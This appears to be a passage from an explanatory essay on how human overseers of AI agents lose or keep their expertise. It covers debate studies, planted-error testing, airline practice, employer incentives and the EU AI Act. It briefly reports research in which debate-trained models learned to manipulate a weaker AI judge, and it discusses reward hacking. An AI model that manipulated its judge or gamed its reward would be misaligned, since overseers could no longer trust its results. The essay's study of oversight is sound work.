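The gain in the first row was statistically significant, but those judges started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way, so their final score isn't clearly better than guessing. When Carro and colleagues added people who had read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61.3 percent were right, which is harder to explain by luck. People were right in three-quarters of the judgements they were most confident about, which made up about 28 percent of the total. A firm could use confidence ratings to decide which cases to send to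 an expert.

The same study also tested AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models were more accurate before the debate than the human judges were after it. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were also more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5 percent compared with 70.1 percent.

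Replacing the human judge with a model might therefore produce more correct answers, at least on questions of fact that may have been covered in the model's training data. But an AI would then make the final judgement, and people would need another way to find out when it was wrong. Using several AI judges helps only if they differ. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time.

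A simpler form of debate can also work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates in which a stronger model proposed answers to coding and logic problems, a critic attacked them, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two combinations, judges did much less checking once there was a critic. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

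If people behave like those AI judges, a critique will help overseers only as far as they can check it. A lawyer's assistant can compare clause 14 with clause 6, but to check a critic's claim that an Ontario court wouldn't enforce clause 14, the assistant needs to know some law or find someone who does. AI help breaks a hard question into smaller ones, but the overseer still needs to know enough about the subject to answer them.

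Models can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which models trained through debate with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to manipulate the judge. In another experiment they cite, debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method did. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing what its trainers want. So debate may make such behaviour less common without eliminating it.

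### When the agent is better than its overseer

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, and found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities in work relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Once an agent is more accurate than the expert overseeing it, the expert will often be wrong when they disagree.

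Suppose an agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. An expert would get 800 right, and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. They will disagree on 230 questions, and the agent will be right on 190 of them. An expert who always overruled the agent would raise the number of mistakes from 50 to 200. But the disagreements include 40 of the agent's 50 mistakes. If the firm can settle the disputed questions correctly, perhaps with a test or a second specialist, only 10 mistakes will remain.

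As the agent improves, finding each mistake with the expert's help takes more work. If the agent gets 990 answers right, it and the expert will disagree on 206 questions, and the agent will be wrong on only eight of them. The firm then has to investigate about 26 disagreements for each mistake it finds, up from about six. That may be worthwhile for a bridge but not for a restaurant's website. Knowing the technique therefore becomes less valuable, but it keeps some value until the agent stops making mistakes that an expert could notice.

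Knowledge of goals and context can stay useful longer, because it may cover facts the agent doesn't have. The buyers of car parts made worse choices than their company's software overall, but they made better choices about new parts, where they could ask suppliers about demand. A clinic's receptionist may know that elderly patients phone instead of using the website, and see at once that an agent's new booking system will leave them without appointments. A better programmer might not notice this. The agent could also learn how these patients book if someone told it or let it read the phone records.

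Agents are also still weaker at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. But the gap is closing. METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models' designs a year ago were "clearly below" it.

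METR's staff could tell that the designs weren't useful because they design such tests themselves. Someone without that experience might have found the same designs convincing. So for work that no computer can mark, people still need technical knowledge to judge how good the agent is, even if they never do the work again.

Knowing how to do the work also affects what people think to ask for. Suppose a manufacturer tells its lawyer that it wants protection in case a supplier delivers late. A lawyer who knows these contracts will ask whether the client wants compensation or the right to buy elsewhere, because most suppliers limit how much they will pay, and a small payment won't restart an idle factory. Someone who knows only the client's business may pass the request to the agent unchanged, then approve a draft that does what the client asked, even if it provides only limited compensation.

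## What keeps overseers competent, and who has reason to pay for it?

People who judge an agent's work need some technical knowledge, and they may lose it if they never do the work themselves. Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer than most employers, and several proposals for AI copy their methods.

### How airlines keep pilots in practice

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sent airlines a safety alert about manual flying. An analysis of flight data had found more handling errors, and the FAA warned that constant use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly from dangerous situations. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload was low. In 2022 the FAA issued longer guidance, which also covers the skill of monitoring the automation.

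This guidance is only advice, but binding American rules require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days and to practise some manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. Since 2019 these have included flying with unreliable airspeed readings, the failure that most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study handled badly. The World Economic Forum article, which says that other professionals need similar practice, is therefore only partly right that "pilots must regularly fly without autopilot".

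Nobody seems to have shown how well the advice works. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was in a poor position to tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. The best support comes from the simulator studies that linked recent practice to more accurate flying. Aviation is a sensible precedent, but it provides only moderate evidence on unaided performance and very little on oversight.

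### Regular unaided work

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee agents should regularly do the underlying task without AI. The cost depends heavily on how an employer sets the amount of unaided work.

Suppose a lawyer needs eight hours to draft a contract by hand and one hour to supervise an agent that drafts it. A lawyer who only supervises completes 40 contracts in a 40-hour week. If the firm has the lawyer draft one contract in ten by hand, the average contract takes 1.7 hours and output falls to about 24 a week. If the firm instead sets aside four hours a week for drafting, the lawyer supervises 36 contracts and drafts half of another.

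The first rule provides nearly five times as much practice but also costs nearly five times as much. Its cost also rises as agents improve. If supervising a contract takes only 15 minutes, the lawyer could supervise 32 in the time it takes to draft one. The four-hour weekly rule always takes a tenth of the lawyer's time, so a firm is more likely to keep to it.

No study has established whether four hours would be enough. As the steady-state example showed, the answer depends on how fast the skill fades and how much practice supervising provides. The choice of work probably matters too. The accountants who relied on their program had lost skill in the difficult parts of fixed-asset accounting, so drafting one difficult indemnity clause might help a lawyer more than drafting a whole routine lease.

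Another related measure is rotation, in which people switch between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a version of it in a flight simulation in 1996. An automated system monitored the engine gauges while people did two other tasks by hand, and at first they caught few of its failures. Some of them then took over the gauges for ten minutes, and after handing them back they caught significantly more of the system's failures.

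This is unusually direct evidence, because the experiment measured oversight performance. But people can't rebuild a lost skill in ten minutes, so the improvement was probably in attention. Hourly rotation may keep people alert, but preserving their competence may require rotating them over months, which the experiment didn't test. Frequent switching also takes up time, because people have to work out what is going on when they return to a task.

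### Simulators and planted errors

A simulator lets people practise handling rare failures without harming anyone. A law firm could build a simple one from its own records, using drafts in which an agent made a serious mistake that somebody later found. A lawyer would review each draft, decide what to do, and then find out what the mistake was. The lawyer would thus get the quick feedback that ordinary review often lacks.

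There is good evidence that simulators can teach skills. In a 2002 trial by Neal Seymour and colleagues, 16 surgical trainees removed a gallbladder under supervision, and those who had practised on a virtual-reality simulator made about a sixth as many errors as the others. But the trial studied trainees learning to operate, so it doesn't show whether a simulator can preserve the judgement of an experienced person who spends most of the week approving an agent's work.

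Planted errors test people during their ordinary work. Airports do this with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in agents' output and responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining.

Planting errors may also help people find real ones, because people are bad at noticing things they rarely see. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer whose agent is nearly always right also rarely sees an error, and planting errors makes them more frequent.

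Measuring one person's skill takes many planted errors. If a lawyer catches eight out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 49 to 94 percent. With 40 out of 50, it is about 67 to 89 percent. At one planted error a month, reaching 50 would take more than four years. A firm could combine its reviewers' results and would learn much sooner whether they were getting worse as a group.

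The firm must also remove every planted error before a contract reaches the client. The errors have to resemble an agent's real ones, which makes them harder to write. Anyone can delete a signature block, but that is easy to spot. It takes an expert to write an indemnity that reads well but fails to protect the client, so a firm that has already lost its experts can't easily test whether its reviewers are competent.

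### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People can also decide what they think before they see the AI's work. The lawyer who lists the necessary clauses before opening the agent's draft does this. The list makes it harder for the draft to shape the lawyer's opinion, and a colleague can check it later.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants chose which ingredients to swap to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make a choice before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to rely less on wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

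The participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Staff may therefore resist this measure even if it works. The designs also gave the most help to people who enjoy thinking hard, who may have needed it least.

The experiment tested decisions in a single session, so it can't show whether judging first preserves skill. There is some reason to expect it would. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke found in 2006 that students who practised recalling a text remembered 56 percent of it a week later, compared with 42 percent for those who reread it. A lawyer who lists clauses from memory is practising recall, while one who only reads the draft is doing something closer to rereading. But remembering a text is a much simpler skill than judging a contract.

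An agent may make hundreds of decisions, and nobody can form a view on all of them in advance without doing most of the agent's work. Forming a view first is practical only for a few important decisions, and the overseer must know enough to choose them.

### Testing what people understand

Periodic tests take little time compared with regular practice. Two days of testing a year is less than 1 percent of working time. Doctors who read mammograms for Britain's breast-screening programme already take such tests through a scheme called PERFORMS, which uses sets of difficult images whose diagnoses are known.

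A firm that uses agents would need to test both how well people work unaided and how well they oversee an agent. For example, it could ask a lawyer to draft a clause, then to find what is wrong with an agent's draft. Scores would be more useful than a pass or fail, because people can get rusty and still pass, as some of Ebbatson's pilots did.

The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference must therefore include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may use AI, so the video is a check on whether they understand a result, however they reached it. An overseer needs a similar understanding of an AI agent's work.

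The rule is an experiment, and it is too early to know whether it works. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and because it is recorded, reviewers can't ask questions. Watching the videos also takes reviewers' time. In November 2026 the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two editions. If every video lasted ten minutes, watching all of them once would take about 278 hours. A law firm could use a check that is harder to fake. Just before a contract goes out, a partner could ask the person who reviewed it why the liability cap is set at that level.

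### Proposals for agents

Mitchell and colleagues collected many more measures, some for agent developers and some for organisations that use agents. They adapted most from earlier research and added a few of their own.

| Measure | How it would work | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning probes | At important moments, the software asks the overseer what evidence would change their mind | Earlier research |
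| Action gating | The agent needs explicit approval before a consequential step, and may offer several options | Earlier research |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together | Earlier research |
| Review times | Software checks whether reviews are getting faster while the approval rate stays the same | Earlier research |
| Requests for evidence | Software checks whether the overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal |
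| Style and fatigue | Software checks whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires | New proposal |
| Separate roles | The person who approves the work gains nothing from approving it | Earlier research |

These measures mostly protect attention or the motivation to look carefully. This helps, but a reviewer who doesn't know what a good indemnity looks like will gain little from being asked to think again. The measures in the inventory that address competence most directly are unaided practice, retraining, rotation, and choosing overseers who know the work.

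*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, so it doesn't test the measures, alone or together. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of surveillance, and that people can game whatever an employer measures. If a firm rewards long reviews, reviewers can leave a draft open without reading it. They also argue that breaks, audits and planted errors keep working even after an overseer's judgement has weakened. This is true of breaks, but audits and planted errors need at least a few people whose judgement is still good.

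In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind set out how a software system should divide work among agents and people. They suggest that it should sometimes give a person a task that an agent could do more efficiently, purely to keep up the person's skill. Experts could also have to write down their reasons for a judgement, or imagine in advance how a plan might fail.

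Tomašev and colleagues propose a staged version for juniors. The system would track what each junior can do and assign tasks slightly beyond that level. An agent would at first work alongside the junior and supply templates, then withdraw this help as the junior improved. In a law firm, a junior might begin by filling in an agent's outline for a lease review, later write the outline, and eventually review a difficult lease alone. The researchers prefer this to having juniors watch agents work, which they consider too passive.

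The proposal is attractive because it would replace some of the practice that juniors used to get from routine work. But it is based on theories of learning and Bainbridge's argument about automation, and Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of it. The nearest evidence is mixed, since the AI tutor in Bastani and colleagues' experiment did no harm but didn't measurably improve exam scores. The system would also have to test juniors without helping them, because any progress they made with its help might be the agent's rather than their own.

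### Why employers may not pay

An employer pays for practice every week, while the benefit is an occasional mistake that somebody catches, perhaps years later. A rough way to compare them is to estimate the employer's yearly gain from practice:

gain = e × g × L × s

Here e is the number of serious errors that reach a reviewer each year, g is the amount by which practice raises the share of those errors the reviewer catches, L is the loss from each missed error, and s is the share of that loss the employer bears.

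Suppose that drafting for four hours a week helps a lawyer catch more of the serious errors in an AI agent's work, raising the share caught by 20 percentage points. If two such errors reach the lawyer each year and a missed error costs €200,000, this practice prevents an average loss of €80,000 a year. If it also costs the firm €40,000 a year in lost fees, the firm gains only if it would have borne more than half of that loss. If clients would have borne most of it, the firm has no financial reason to pay for the practice, even though the loss prevented is twice the cost.

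Better agents weaken the case for paying for practice further. If only one serious error reaches the lawyer every five years, practice prevents an average loss of €8,000 a year. It is then worth €40,000 to the firm and its clients combined only if the remaining errors are at least five times as costly. Some firms may therefore be reasonable to stop paying for practice. Hospitals and nuclear plants should keep paying for it, because one missed error there can kill people.

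Firms can't easily do this calculation, because they rarely know how many more errors their reviewers would catch with practice. The cost of practice, though, appears in this month's accounts, so a manager under pressure will probably cut practice first. Productivity targets make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing those that discourage careful checking. The company that He and colleagues studied told its developers to double their output, and a target like that leaves little time for writing code by hand.

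### Who takes the blame

How much of the loss an employer bears also depends on whom people blame. When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it may take the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding human experts to a chain of agents merely to absorb liability.

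In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber settled with the victim's family but faced no criminal charges. The driver could brake and so had some control, but the company had designed a job in which a lapse of attention was likely.

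A lawyer who has to approve ten contracts a day could be in a weaker position. Gaube and colleagues point out that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control. If the firm dismisses that lawyer over a client's complaint, it may never ask whether the job left enough time for reading or practice.

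Firms that bear the cost of their errors have reason to preserve skill. A law firm sells judgement, and a client who loses money on a bad contract can sue the firm and take future business elsewhere. Its partners may also need to defend a contract in a negotiation, where an agent's approval won't persuade the other side. IBM's decision to hire more graduates suggests that some large employers think about their future supply of experts.

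This argument is strong where errors are visible and expensive, but weaker where they are hard to see. The accounting firm in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study had good reason to care about its clients' accounts but still let the skill disappear. Liability also gives a firm a reason to reduce its losses by any available means. The firm might buy a second agent to check the first, take out insurance, or limit its liability in its terms of business, all of which may be cheaper than having lawyers draft by hand.

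Insurers might see the problem more clearly than any single firm. An error that happens once in twenty years at one firm happens about fifty times a year across a thousand similar firms. An insurer could learn whether firms that test their reviewers make fewer claims and, if so, charge them less. Overseers also have a reason to practise, because those who remain hard to replace are more likely to keep what Friedman called responsible autonomy. But they usually can't practise during working hours without their employer's agreement.

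### What European law requires

Where clients, patients or the public bear the losses, the law could require employers to keep their overseers competent. Three articles of the European Union's AI Act come close to this, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, weakened one and postponed the other two.

Article 4 used to require organisations that develop or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller ones in particular.

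Even the old duty would not have protected domain competence. The Act's current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as the knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A lawyer who knows that agents sometimes invent court cases has some AI literacy, even if they can no longer draft a contract.

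Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, a provider (usually the developer) must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that a duty to make people aware of the bias is enough, because the bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias.

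The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, comes closest to protecting expertise. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. This addresses part of Elish's concern, since a person without authority or support shouldn't be the overseer. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows the same wording in the text that has applied since the amendments.

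| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Already applies; current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers | Systems that people can oversee effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

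The earlier date applies to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. For some regulated products, the Commission can limit Article 14 if other EU law gives equivalent protection. An agent that drafts commercial contracts or writes ordinary business software would usually not count as high-risk, so its users would have only the duty in Article 4.

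None of the three articles explicitly requires anyone to maintain or measure an overseer's competence over time. Article 26 arguably does so by implication, because an overseer who has forgotten how to do the work no longer has the necessary competence. But it sets no test, minimum amount of practice or schedule for checking. Deployers must monitor the AI system, but not how well the overseer catches its errors. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but six months of logs can't show a decline over several years.

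Some of this could change without new legislation. The Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and these could explain what competence means and recommend periodic tests. Other rules may also fill part of the gap. For example, a doctor who oversees an AI tool must still meet the medical profession's requirements. The World Economic Forum article goes further and calls for regular practice without AI to be an institutional requirement.

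The legal scholar Ben Green has a more basic objection to laws of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. The policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe and by shifting responsibility from the agency that chose it to the person who operates it. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly warns that common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are often too optimistic.

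Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public could then review the decision. Green wrote about government algorithms, many of which produce a score or a recommendation, but the argument applies at least as well to agents, because their work is harder to check.

To deal with lost expertise, a law based on this idea would have to require organisations to repeat the test every year or two, with new planted errors. A single test before deployment would not be enough, because the overseers would still have the skills they had gained by doing the work. If overseers caught fewer errors in later tests, their organisation would have to change how it used the agent. Employers would also have a financial reason to pay for practice, since they could lose permission to use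 a profitable system if their overseers' skills declined.
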